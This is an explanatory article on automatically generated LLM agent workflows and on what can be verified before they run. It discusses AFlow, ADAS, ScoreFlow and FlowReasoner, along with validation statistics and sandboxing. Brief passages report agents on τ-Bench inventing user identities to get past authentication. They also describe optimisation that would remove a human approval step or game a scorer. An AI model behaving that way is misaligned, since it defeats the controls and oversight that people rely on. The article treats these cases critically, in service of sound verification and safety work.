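# Automatically generated agent workflows and what can be verified before they run

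## What an agent workflow is, and what can be checked before it runs

An agent workflow is an executable arrangement of model calls, tool calls and decisions that carries out a task. The model is usually a large language model, which is trained on text and responds to a written instruction (a prompt) with text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine, a database or a mail server. People wrote the early workflows by hand. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly built systems that search for good workflows automatically, or that have a language model write a new one for each request. These systems can produce more workflows than anyone has time to read, so it matters how much software can verify about a workflow before the workflow runs.

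Definitions of "workflow" vary. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word for models and tools that follow predefined code paths, and calls a system an "agent" when the model directs its own process. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, count both as workflows and ask how much of the structure exists before the run begins. The broader usage suits generated workflows better, since a model may write the whole path but finish it before the first step starts.

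### One workflow, written three ways

Suppose a company wants help with its customer email. A program classifies each message, drafts a reply, gets a person's approval and sends the reply. In Python it might look like this, where `classify` and `write_reply` call a language model:

```python
def handle(email):
    label = classify(email)
    if label == "spam":
        return "closed"
    note = ""
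    for attempt in range(3):
        draft = write_reply(email, label, note)
        approved, note = ask_person(email, draft)
        if approved:
            send(email, draft)
            return "sent"
    return "left for staff"
```

The same workflow as a graph:

```
start --> classify --other--> draft --> approve --yes--> send --> end
             |                  ^          |
             |                  +----no----+
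             |                             |
             +--spam--> end                +--third no--> end
```

Each step is a node. An edge is an arrow from one node to another, showing which step may follow or which output feeds which step. The workflow branches at `classify`, which has two edges leaving it. The edge from `approve` back to `draft` makes a loop, so the model can try again with the reviewer's note. Without that edge, the graph would be a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every edge has a direction and no route visits the same node twice. Loops need a limit, which here is three drafts. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, LangGraph, a toolkit for building workflows as graphs, stops any run that exceeds a set number of rounds (10,007 by default in current versions).

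A structured text file can hold the same information:

```yaml
name: answer-email
inputs: [email]
defaults: {note: ""}
steps:
  - id: classify
    kind: model
    reads: [email]
    writes: [label]
    next: {spam: end, other: draft}
  - id: draft
    kind: model
    reads: [email, label, note]
    writes: [draft]
    next: approve
  - id: approve
    kind: person
    reads: [email, draft]
    writes: [approved, note]
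    next: {yes: send, no: draft}
    max_visits: 3        # then end
  - id: send
    kind: tool
    reads: [email, draft]
    next: end
```

The `next` lines give the control flow, which is the order in which steps run. The `reads` and `writes` lines give the data flow, which is what passes between steps. *ProAgent* (2023), an early system in which a model writes workflows, puts data flow in JSON (another structured text format) and control flow in Python. Commercial toolkits have since adopted text files too. Microsoft uses a layout much like the one above, with a list of actions that each have a kind and an identifier.

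A workflow's form affects what a checker can do. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) chose code for *AFlow* because Python can express any branch or loop, while plain acyclic graphs need extra machinery to express conditions naturally. But a checker must then work out the possible paths from the code, whereas a graph or a text file lists them. The least formal option is to write the workflow as plain instructions in a prompt, which *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) describes as flexible and readable but harder to validate.

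### Templates, per-query workflows and traces

The email workflow is a template, which the company fixes before deployment and reuses for every message. A template may contain branches and loops, so two emails can take different routes through it, but those routes are all set in advance. A per-query workflow is one that a system generates for a single input just before running it. For a complaint in Portuguese with an invoice attached, the system might generate a workflow that translates the message, looks up the invoice, drafts a reply, gets approval and sends the reply. For a thank-you note, the workflow might only draft a reply, get approval and send it.

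A trace is the record of one run of a workflow. Yue and colleagues define it formally as a sequence of states, actions, observations and costs. For one message, it might show that the model returned "billing", that the reviewer refused the first draft because it promised a refund, and that the second draft went out after four minutes. A trace can't show what would have happened on a branch that the run didn't take.

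### Designing a workflow as a search problem

Once a workflow is a piece of text or code, a program can vary it and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues state the problem this way. Let *T* be the task and let *S* be the space of all workflows under consideration, that is, every combination of prompts, models, model settings and connections between steps. Let *G*(*W*, *T*) be the score of workflow *W* on the task. The aim is to find

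$$W^* = \arg\max_{W \in S} G(W, T)$$

which is the workflow in *S* with the highest score. In practice *G* is a validation score, the measured success on held-back examples. *S* gets large fast. With three possible models and fifty candidate prompts for each of the two model steps in the email workflow, there are already 22,500 combinations before anyone moves an edge, and trying each on 100 emails would take over two million runs. Search methods therefore test a small share of the space. Many have an optimiser model propose the changes, while an executor model performs the steps of each candidate. Some also supply operators, ready-made groups of nodes such as "generate five answers and vote", which the search can insert as one piece.

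A higher score may cost more to obtain. Yue and colleagues therefore write the goal as quality minus weighted cost:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[R - \lambda C\right]$$

Here *R* is the quality of a run, *C* is the money, time or computation it uses, and λ sets how much each unit of *C* counts against quality. The average covers the inputs, the workflows a generator may produce for each input, and the randomness of each run. Suppose one workflow answers 80 percent of emails well at 1 cent per email, and another answers 84 percent well at 5 cents. If a cent counts as much as two percentage points, the cheaper workflow scores higher, 78 to 74, but if a cent counts as half a point, the more expensive one does, 81.5 to 79.5.

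Neither formula protects anything that the score leaves out. The approval step in the email workflow takes up staff time, and if reviewers accept nearly every draft, removing the step barely changes the measured quality of replies. A search that maximises quality minus cost would then tend to remove it. The company could add a penalty for unapproved emails, but the penalty would apply only to violations that occurred in the test runs. The other option is to exclude from *S* every workflow that can send emails without approval, which requires a way to recognise those workflows.

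In the earliest of these methods, *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), a programmer writes the pipeline in Python and declares only the inputs and outputs of each model step, for example "question -> answer". A compiler then runs the pipeline on training examples, keeps the runs whose final answers pass a chosen measure, and adds steps from those runs to the prompts as demonstrations. On school mathematics problems, this raised the development-set accuracy of one program, in which GPT-3.5 reasons before answering, from 50.0 to 80.3 percent. The compiler does not change the order of the steps, although it has an option to run several copies of the pipeline and combine their answers.

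In *GPTSwarm*, Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the connections between agents adjustable. They gave each possible edge a probability, sampled graphs from those probabilities, scored them, and used a reinforcement-learning method to make the edges of high-scoring graphs more likely. In one experiment they mixed equal numbers of truthful agents and agents programmed to give wrong answers. Training brought the group's score back to about that of a single truthful agent, but no higher. A group of seven agents with different roles beat that baseline by 2.1 percent. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), which introduced a competing method, found that learning the edges did more to remove edges and save computation than to raise scores, and that prompt tuning contributed more to performance. Later systems search over whole workflows. AFlow, for instance, edits complete programs, so it can add a step,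 branch or loop as easily as a new prompt.

### Five things to know before trusting a workflow

A company about to connect the email workflow to its real mailbox might want to know five things, some of which are much harder to establish than others.

The easiest thing to check is whether the workflow is well formed. If someone types `next: aprove` in the text file, the draft goes to a step that doesn't exist. If someone deletes the line that leads to `send`, the workflow never sends an email. A program can find both faults by reading the file. LangGraph requires developers to compile a graph before running it, and compilation checks its structure for problems such as orphaned nodes.

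Next, every step should get the data it reads. The `draft` step reads the reviewer's note, but on the first pass no reviewer has written one. Without the line `defaults: {note: ""}`, the first draft would fail on every message. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes a similar check in agents.json, a format for chaining calls to online services. The format's rules ensure that references, data types and field paths are consistent. The check has to cover every route into a step, since a field may exist on one branch and not on another. It covers only the form of the data, so an empty draft would pass.

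The company may also have a policy, a rule about permitted behaviour, such as "a person approves before any email goes out". The graph satisfies this policy if every path from `start` to `send` passes through `approve` and leaves by the "yes" edge. Violations can be easy to miss. In LangGraph, a node can have a fixed edge, which the run always follows, or it can choose the next node during the run. LangChain warns developers not to mix the two because both paths can run. If a developer adds a route from `draft` to `approve` but forgets to delete an old fixed edge from `draft` to `send`, the email would go out while the reviewer is still reading it. *Agentproof* (2026) checks rules of this kind by finding which nodes a path can reach, without running the workflow.

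A workflow can pass all these checks and still join incompatible steps. Suppose someone inserts a `polish` step between `approve` and `send`, where a model improves the wording. Every step has its data and every path includes an approval, yet the customer receives a text that no person approved. To catch this, each step needs a contract with a precondition, which must hold before the step starts, and a postcondition, which the step is supposed to make true. The precondition of `send` is that a person has approved this exact text. It no longer holds if `polish` changes the text after `approve`. *Lean4Agent* (2026) checks contracts of this sort, assuming that a model step can produce a result that meets its postconditions if its preconditions hold.

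The last question is whether the workflow gives right answers, such as labeling a furious complaint as a complaint and stating the company's refund terms correctly in the reply. No check of the graph can settle this, because the answer depends on what a language model writes. A programmer can often read the code of an ordinary function such as `send` and reason about all inputs at once, but a language model has no such readable rule. Its output depends on an enormous number of learned parameters, may differ between two runs on the same email, and, as Khattab and colleagues note, is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. There is also no formal definition of a good reply to test the output against.

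The rest has to be measured on a sample, so the results are uncertain. If the workflow handles 90 of 100 test emails correctly, the true rate is probably between 84 and 96 percent. If 300 test emails produce no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1 percent, or 100 a week for a company with 10,000 emails a week. These figures apply only to emails like the ones in the test and to the same version of the model.

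The approval rule avoids this problem because checking it requires almost no assumptions about the model. The graph has an edge for every label `classify` can return, and the checker follows them all. The check still depends on someone having stated the rule correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the field. It cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its translations were grammatical 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a grammatical rule with the wrong meaning can let a faulty workflow pass. For example, if a model turns the approval policy into "the workflow contains an approval step", the version with the forgotten edge passes.

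### Before, during and after the run

Checks also differ in when they happen. A static check examines the text or graph of a workflow without running it. A run-time check examines outputs or proposed actions while the workflow runs. After the run, a person or a program can inspect the trace. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and classed 15 as checking before execution, 8 during it and 6 after it. The other 9 have no defined time for checking.

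A static check can reject a workflow before it does any harm, but it needs the complete workflow. A run-time check can handle steps that a model generates during the run, and it has access to real data. For example, a few lines of code just before `send` could compare the outgoing text with the approved text and catch the `polish` fault. But a run-time check can't examine steps that the model hasn't generated yet. Inspecting traces after the run helps with audits and with improving the next version, but it's too late to stop the email from reaching the customer.

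Blocking an unsafe action doesn't complete the task, so a run-time check also seems to need a safe way for the agent to continue. Dantas and colleagues studied agents on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer transactions with written rules. Blocking up to 94 percent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. The agents invented user identities to get past authentication or found another unsafe route. This is a single study, and the reviewers want to see it replicated. Agent-C got better results by making the model generate a permitted action in place of the forbidden one. GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and its task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

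How much can be checked in advance also depends on how long the workflow exists before it runs. The company can examine a template once, test it on hundreds of emails and rely on the results for as long as the template, the model and the kind of email stay the same. A per-query workflow exists only briefly before it runs. A program has time to check its graph, but nobody has tested that particular workflow on held-back examples, so any validation score describes the generator's average output. When a model picks each step only after seeing the result of the last one, there is no finished graph to check. Dantas and colleagues consider this the dominant mode in realistic deployments.

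## AFlow: searching for a workflow by running candidates

AFlow, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, searches for a workflow template using example problems with known answers. It generates up to 20 versions, runs each on part of the example set, and keeps the one with the highest validation score. Yue and colleagues class such searches as static optimisation because the template is complete before deployment. Zhang and colleagues describe no check on a version before it runs, so all the evidence about it comes from running it.

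### What the search can change

Each node in AFlow is one call to a language model, with four settings: the model, the prompt, the output format and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Zhang and colleagues fix every setting except the prompt to make the search smaller. The optimiser model can then change the prompts and the edges between nodes.

The edges are Python code. A line that puts one step's output into the next step's prompt is an edge, and an `if` or a `for` around a model call controls whether or how often that call runs. The search can therefore use any branch or loop that Python allows, but static checks are harder.

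The optimiser model also has seven operators to build with:

- Generate writes an answer or a piece of code.
- Format rewrites an answer in the form the task requires.
- Review and Revise criticises an answer in one model call and rewrites it in another.
- Ensemble shows a model several answers, labelled with letters, and returns the one the model picks.
- Test runs a generated program on sample test cases. If the program fails, a model gets the error message and tries to repair it, up to three times.
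- Programmer has a model write Python code for the problem, runs the code and returns the output. It also allows three attempts.
- Custom is a single model call with a prompt that the optimiser model writes.

Here, in simplified form, is the workflow that AFlow found for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises:

```python
async def workflow(problem):
    programs = []
    for _ in range(3):
        programs.append(await generate_code(problem))
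    best = await ensemble(problem, programs)
    result = await test(problem, best)
    if result.passed:
        return result.program
    return await custom(problem, result, prompt=FIX_CODE)
```

The search reached this version in round 14. The workflow writes three programs, has a model choose one, and tests it. If the Test operator's own repairs fail, one more model call attempts a fix, and the last line returns the resulting program without testing it. A programmer reviewing the code might add the missing test, but the search would keep it only if it raised the score.

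### One round of the search

Before the first round, AFlow randomly assigns 20 percent of the examples to validation and 80 percent to a final test. It runs a blank template, a single model call with no special prompt, five times on the validation problems and keeps the problems whose scores varied most between runs. These problems help distinguish candidates, but they are no longer a random sample of the task.

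AFlow begins each round by selecting an existing workflow as the parent. The optimiser model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments) then edits it. The model's prompt contains the parent's code, previous edits to that parent and how each affected the score, and a log of problems the parent got wrong, with the expected answers. The model must return a complete workflow with a single modification. The prompt suggests techniques such as review, revision, voting and loops.

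AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation problems and averages the scores. It then stores the edit and its score with the parent, marked as a success or a failure. The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the top three workflows go five rounds without improving.

Zhang and colleagues call this a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. In a game program, each point in the tree is a position, and the program estimates its value by playing on from there. In AFlow, each point is a whole workflow, and the points below it are edited versions of it. AFlow can score a workflow directly, so it uses the tree mostly as a record. When the search returns to an old workflow, the optimiser model gets a list of the edits that have already helped or failed there.

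### Choosing the parent

AFlow draws the parent at random from the three best workflows so far and the blank template. With *n* workflows in the draw, and a score of *s*ᵢ for workflow *i*, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

The first term gives every workflow an equal share, and the second favours high scores. λ sets the balance between the two, and α sets how steeply the probability falls as the score falls. The paper's main text gives λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4.

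With the same two constants, the scale of the scores affects how strongly the search favors the best workflow. If three workflows score 90, 85 and 80, the exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to 1.154. The best workflow's selection probability is 0.2/3 + 0.8 × 1/1.154, or about 0.76, and the other two have probabilities of about 0.16 and 0.08. If the same scores are written as 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the exponentials become 1, 0.980 and 0.961, and the probabilities are almost equal at 0.339, 0.333 and 0.328.

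The AFlow paper does not state whether the formula takes scores as fractions or percentages. Its printed search log uses fractions, while its main results use percentages. An appendix also swaps the constants, with λ = 0.4 and α = 0.2. With those constants and percentage scores, the formula gives 0.53, 0.28 and 0.19. Anyone rebuilding AFlow from the paper alone has to guess which to use, and the choice affects the formula's output.

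With λ = 0.2 and four workflows in the draw, each has at least a 5 percent chance of being picked, so the search can always start again from the blank template. Zhang and colleagues argue that the search will find the best workflow in a finite number of rounds, provided the optimiser model always has some chance of making an improvement. They give no convergence rate, so readers can't use the argument to judge the result after 20 rounds.

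### Two searches, round by round

The search on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, began with the blank template, and rounds 2 and 3 each added an operator. In round 5 the optimiser model added a review step that changed answers without any further reasoning, and accuracy fell. Rounds 8 and 10 made targeted changes to prompts. In round 14 the optimiser model added a step that rephrased each problem, but the rephrasing focused on discount information, and accuracy fell again. That edit may have been a reaction to a few logged failures. Neither mistake did lasting harm, because later rounds could go back to a better parent workflow.

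For MATH, a set of competition problems, the paper prints the scores as well. The experiment used 617 problems of the highest difficulty level from four subjects. This is part of the tree, with validation scores in percent:

```
round 1    48.7   blank template
|-- round 8    43.4   add Ensemble
`-- round 2    52.4   add Programmer, then a step to tidy the answer
    |-- round 6    47.2   add Ensemble
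    `-- round 3    52.8   add Ensemble
        |-- round 5    55.1   add a detailed step-by-step solution
        |-- round 9    53.8   add a detailed step-by-step solution
        `-- round 10   50.4   add a step-by-step solution
```

Round 5 has the highest score in the log. More than half of its gain over the blank template came in round 2, when the workflow began to calculate with Python.

The optimiser model described its edits in rounds 5 and 9 in identical words, and those in round 10 almost identically, yet the three scores range from 50.4 to 55.1. Rounds 3 and 6 also share a description and a parent, and their scores differ by more than five points. Some of this variation must come from differences in the code and prompts behind the descriptions, and some may be chance. Every score in the log is a multiple of 1/595, which fits 119 problems run five times each. If so, round 5 had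 8 more correct answers out of 595 than round 9.

Three other candidates scored zero, most likely because their code didn't work. One of them, from round 12, has the same parent and description as the candidate from round 16, which scored 52.1. A check that rejected broken code before the run could have saved those three rounds.

### ADAS, which keeps a list instead of a tree

Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) earlier in 2024. Like AFlow, it has a model write workflows as code. The main difference is how much of the search history goes into the optimiser model's prompt. AFlow's prompt covers the history of one parent workflow, while ADAS keeps all its past designs in one linear archive and includes every one, distinguished only by order and score. Zhang and colleagues argue that the ADAS prompt fills up with irrelevant designs as the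 search goes on, so the model keeps exploring and rarely refines anything.

AFlow and ADAS produced very different workflows for HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one passage. The ADAS workflow makes 14 model calls. It asks three "experts" for an answer, then runs two rounds of retrieving information, verifying it and having three agents refine the answers. A last agent then decides. AFlow's workflow makes five calls: three to answer the question, one to choose among the answers and one to shorten the chosen answer to a phrase. It scored 73.5, compared with 64.5 for ADAS.

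The ADAS workflow also has a fault that its score alone would not show. Its "Knowledge Retrieval Agent" is an ordinary model call instructed to retrieve information from a knowledge base, but nothing in the printed code connects it to one. The model can only produce text that looks like retrieved information, and the next step is another model call instructed to verify that text.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed AFlow, ran the competing system, ADAS, themselves for 30 rounds. A difference in memory is a plausible reason for AFlow's lead, but the experiment didn't isolate it, because AFlow also differed in its operators, its prompt and how it chose a parent workflow.

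### Results on six benchmarks

The table gives test scores from 2024, all with GPT-4o-mini as the executor model. "Five answers and a vote" is self-consistency, in which a model reasons through the problem five times and the most common answer is used. It had the best average score of the six methods designed by hand.

| Method | HotpotQA | DROP | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
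| One direct call | 68.1 | 68.3 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 72.8 |
| Five answers and a vote | 68.9 | 78.8 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| ADAS | 64.5 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 73.5 | 80.6 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |

DROP tests reading comprehension with some arithmetic, and HumanEval tests writing short Python functions. The paper reports that AFlow beat the manual methods by 5.7 percent and ADAS by 19.5 percent. Those figures are relative, and the absolute gaps are 4.3 and 13.1 points. The larger gap is partly due to ADAS's poor results here, which were worse than one direct call on five of the six benchmarks.

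AFlow's largest gains over the manual methods were on MBPP and MATH, where it could run code and the manual methods only called a model. On MBPP, AFlow's Test operator could also try each program on the first of the problem's own test cases. Adding the same tools to a simple workflow by hand might have produced much of the improvement without any search. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search from that of the tools, and it doesn't show whether one agent could do as well as the whole workflow.

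Zhang and colleagues tested the operators by repeating the GSM8K search without them. The score was 93.1 percent without the operators and 93.5 percent with them. Even with 1,000 test problems, each score would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the test can't show much about the operators either way. Without an Ensemble operator, AFlow still found a workflow that solves the problem in three ways and compares the results. Zhang and colleagues present this as an independent discovery. But the standard optimiser prompt recommends ensembles by name and explains how they work, so if they used that prompt in this experiment, the idea came from a human.

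These benchmarks left little room for improvement even in 2024. With one call per problem, GPT-4o solved 93.9 percent of the HumanEval test problems, and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini solved 92.7 percent of GSM8K. The highest-level MATH problems were still hard for GPT-4o-mini, but today's models are far stronger. The table is now mostly useful as a historical comparison of methods that all used the same weak executor.

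AFlow did less well in a later test on a different kind of task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, had it learn a workflow for planning the analysis of satellite data. They gave it 248 example tasks and tested it on 996 others, with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. One of their measures, from 0 to 1, rewards a plan for including essential tools and penalises it for adding unnecessary ones. AFlow scored 0.44, only slightly more than the 0.42 scored by a prompt to think step by step. A debate between three agents scored 0.57, and Li and colleagues' own system scored 0.63. AFlow tied for first place on a measure of how closely the order of steps matched the reference plan, but its plans often lacked a tool they needed.

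### Moving a workflow to another model, and what it costs

A search tunes a workflow to one executor model. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the result transfers by running two HumanEval workflows on four models. The workflow found with GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7 percent on that model, 93.9 on DeepSeek-V2.5, 96.2 on GPT-4o and 95.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, higher than every manual method on each model. The workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7 percent on that model but only 90.8 on GPT-4o-mini, lower than the score from generating five answers and taking a vote. A company that changes its executor model should therefore measure the workflow again.

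One of AFlow's better results is the low price of running its finished workflows. Calling GPT-4o once for each HumanEval test problem cost 64 cents in total and scored 93.9 percent. GPT-4o-mini with its AFlow workflow cost 5 cents and scored 94.7 percent. DeepSeek-V2.5, using the workflow found for GPT-4o-mini, matched GPT-4o's score for 3 cents. Taking five answers from GPT-4o-mini and voting among them cost 18 cents and scored 91.6 percent.

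These figures exclude the cost of the search. A full search on HumanEval runs up to 20 workflows five times each on about 33 problems, or about 3,300 runs. If the average candidate costs as much to run as the final workflow, those runs cost about $1.30 in total, plus the calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the edits. At those prices, replacing GPT-4o with the cheaper workflow would recover the $1.30 after roughly 290 problems. For a longer task where one run costs a dollar, the same number of runs would cost $3,300.

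### What a validation score establishes

AFlow validates workflows on a fifth of HumanEval's 164 problems, or about 33, and its filter may leave fewer. If a workflow solves 30 of 33, its validation score is 90.9 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 76 to 97 percent. Solving one problem more or less changes the score by three points, which is as large as AFlow's lead over the best manual method on this benchmark.

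All candidates face the same problems, which helps because a hard problem lowers every score. But only the problems that one workflow solves and the other fails show which of the two is better. If the first workflow solves two problems that the second fails, and they agree on the other 31, the first leads by six points. Two equally good workflows that differ on two problems would produce that result one time in four.

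Choosing the highest of many scores makes the winner's score too high on average. If 20 candidates each have a true success rate of 90 percent and their errors are independent, the top scorer will solve an average of 32.4 of the 33 problems, or 98 percent. That is eight points above its true success rate, even though the search has not found a better workflow.

Real candidates are edits of one another, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. If a quarter of the variance in each score is specific to that candidate, the bias falls to roughly five points. Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. With a larger validation set of 1,000 problems, the bias would be less than two points even if the errors were independent.

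Running each candidate five times does not solve this. With *n* problems and *m* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

Here σ_b² measures how much the chance of success varies between problems, and σ_w² measures how much the result varies between runs on the same problem. Extra runs reduce only the second term. If the executor model solves the same 90 percent of the problems every time, all five runs give the same score, and the standard error stays at about 5 points. If every problem instead had a 90 percent chance of success on each run, five runs would cut the standard error to 2.3 points. AFlow's experiments are probably nearer the first case, since they used a temperature of zero for every model except DeepSeek-V2.5.

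The search can also fit the validation problems more directly. The optimiser model receives the expected answers to problems that the parent workflow got wrong, so it can write prompts that suit those problems and few others. More runs on the same problems would confirm the improvement but not show whether it extends to other problems.

The usual remedy is to measure the chosen workflow once on problems that played no part in the search. AFlow's benchmark results come from such a test set, which for HumanEval has 131 problems. This removes the bias from choosing the winner, but sampling error remains. The gap between 94.7 and 91.6 percent is only four problems. The remedy fails if people choose again after seeing the test scores. EvoAgentX's *AFlow Optimizer*, a separate implementation, by default tests the workflow with the highest validation score, but users can also ask it to test several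 rounds. If they then report the best one, they are using the test set as a second validation set.

Even an accurate score measures only what the scorer rewards. HotpotQA compares the words of an answer with those of a reference, so extra words lower the score. This is why the last step of AFlow's workflow for HotpotQA cuts the answer to a short phrase. On MATH, the optimiser model learned from the logs to have final answers put in a box, a convention of the typesetting system LaTeX. These changes are useful if the user wants that format, but they don't improve the reasoning, and a higher score could come from either kind of improvement.

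The problem is greater when no answer key exists. For open-ended tasks, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the results out of 20 and compared its grades with three paid human annotators' grades. In a search for a workflow that proposes research ideas, GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on the best and the worst of eight rounds, but GPT-4o gave the worst round 17.6 points and the annotators gave it 9.7. In another search, the task was to write a novel, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own had declined to do, saying that it could not write exactly 20,000 words. The winning workflow produced 27,000 words, and GPT-4o gave the result full marks.

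The company with the email workflow could use AFlow if it had a few hundred old messages and a good way to score replies. A high test score would be evidence that the workflow handles similar messages well on average. It would not show that every reply still gets approval or that the workflow still refuses harmful requests. Optimising for another goal can weaken those refusals.

### Running candidates that nobody has checked

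AFlow has to execute a workflow to score it, so any harm a bad candidate can do may happen during the search. The optimiser model writes the workflow's Python code, and the Programmer operator runs further code that the executor model writes while solving a problem. In the paper's listing, that operator passes the code to `exec`, a Python function that runs text as a program. The listing sets a 180-second time limit but shows no barrier between the generated code and the rest of the computer. Code run this way can normally read or delete files and open network connections with the same permissions as the search itself. The time limit is also unreliable, because its cancellation method can't stop a Python thread that is already running.

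Such a search should therefore run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real accounts or important data. This is simple enough for mathematics problems but takes more work for the email workflow. With 100 validation messages, five runs per candidate and 20 rounds, the search would run candidates on messages 10,000 times. The company would need a fake `send` function so that no customer received the test emails. It would also need a simulated reviewer, since no employee could approve that many drafts. The validation score would then depend on how closely the simulated reviewer resembled a real one.

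## FlowReasoner, ScoreFlow and MaAS: a new workflow for each query

AFlow produces one template for all inputs of a given kind, which can waste money on easy inputs and handle unusual ones badly. Suppose 70 percent of the company's emails are simple and 30 percent are complicated. A one-call workflow answers 95 percent of the simple emails well but only 40 percent of the complicated ones, at 1 cent per email. A five-call workflow answers 90 percent of the simple emails and 80 percent of the complicated ones well, at 5 cents per email. If a single template has to handle every email, the five-call workflow gives more good answers, 87 percent against 78.5 percent. Using the one-call workflow for simple emails and the five-call workflow for complicated ones would give 90.5 percent good answers at an average of 2.2 cents per email.

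These figures assume that the system always recognises a complicated email. If it picks the wrong workflow for one email in five, the success rate falls to 87.4 percent, almost the same as with the longer template, but the average cost is still only 2.5 cents.

A template with a branch could make the same choice. Generating a workflow for each query makes more sense when inputs vary too much for anyone to list the branches in advance. In *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, and argue that no single system is best at both reading files and searching the web.

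### Training a model to write workflows

In *ScoreFlow*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to write a Python workflow for each problem. The model's prompt contains the problem, a one-call template to improve on, and descriptions of operators based on AFlow's. They trained it on a fifth of the problems from the six benchmarks that AFlow used. For each problem, the model writes eight workflows, GPT-4o-mini executes them, and each gets a score from 0 to 1. On mathematics and programming problems, the score is the share of three runs that succeed. Any two workflows for the same problem with different scores form a training pair, with a winner *w* and a loser *l*.

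The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a workflow *y* written in response to prompt *x*, define

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the probability of the workflow under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference copy, and β sets the scale. DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)\right]$$

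where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the reference. The size of the win plays no part, so a win by 2/3 to 1/3, which may be luck, counts as much as a win by 1 to 0.

ScoreFlow's version, Score-DPO, uses the scores *s* in two places. With the default settings, it minimises

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{(w,l)\sim P^*}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_w r_w - (1-s_l)\, r_l\big)\right], \qquad P^*(w,l) \propto (s_w - s_l)^3$$

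The first expression changes how much each workflow counts within a pair. If the losing workflow scored 2/3, its term has a weight of only 1/3, so training does little to discourage a workflow that mostly worked. The second expression changes how often training uses each pair. A pair with scores of 1 and 0 comes up 27 times as often as one with scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

ScoreFlow averaged 85.3 percent on the six benchmarks, compared with 83.2 for the same system trained with ordinary DPO and 80.6 for AFlow. The paper's headline gain of 8.2 percent matches ScoreFlow's lead over the average of all eight baselines, but its lead over AFlow, the best of them, is 4.7 points. Part of that lead may come from running AFlow with GPT-4o-mini as its optimiser, a weaker model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in AFlow's own experiments. Increasing the exponent in Score-DPO from 2 to 3 raised the MATH score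 from 61.4 to 64.4 percent. Wang, Yang and colleagues report this comparison on test problems, so if they used it to choose the exponent, the final score is slightly too high.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FlowReasoner*, trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters to improve a workflow over several rounds. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, first produced about 1,400 examples of designing, running and revising a workflow, which the two models learned to imitate. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a query and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward combines the share of tests passed with measures of the code's complexity and the variety of the workflows. This stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 78.9 to 80.5 percent, but the 14-billion-parameter model's only from 81.5 to 81.9 percent.

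FlowReasoner also needs feedback after deployment. In each of ten rounds per query, it writes or revises a workflow, runs it and scores the answer on test cases. Gao and colleagues therefore limited their experiments to programming problems, which come with tests. Their formula selects the workflow whose answer agrees best with the correct answer to the query. If the same tests were used to calculate the reported accuracy, the result is closer to the best of ten attempts than to a single attempt. The email company could not use this method because new emails don't come with correct answers.

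The headline comparison is 81.9 percent for FlowReasoner, 76.8 for MaAS and 75.6 for AFlow. But FlowReasoner's executor was o1-mini, a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini in the standard MaAS setup, which Gao and colleagues followed for the other two. They also tested FlowReasoner with GPT-4o-mini:

| System and executor model | BigCodeBench | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini alone | 57.7 | 95.4 | 74.2 |
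| FlowReasoner, o1-mini | 63.5 | 97.3 | 92.2 |
| FlowReasoner, GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
| MaAS, GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
| AFlow, GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 94.2 | 82.4 |

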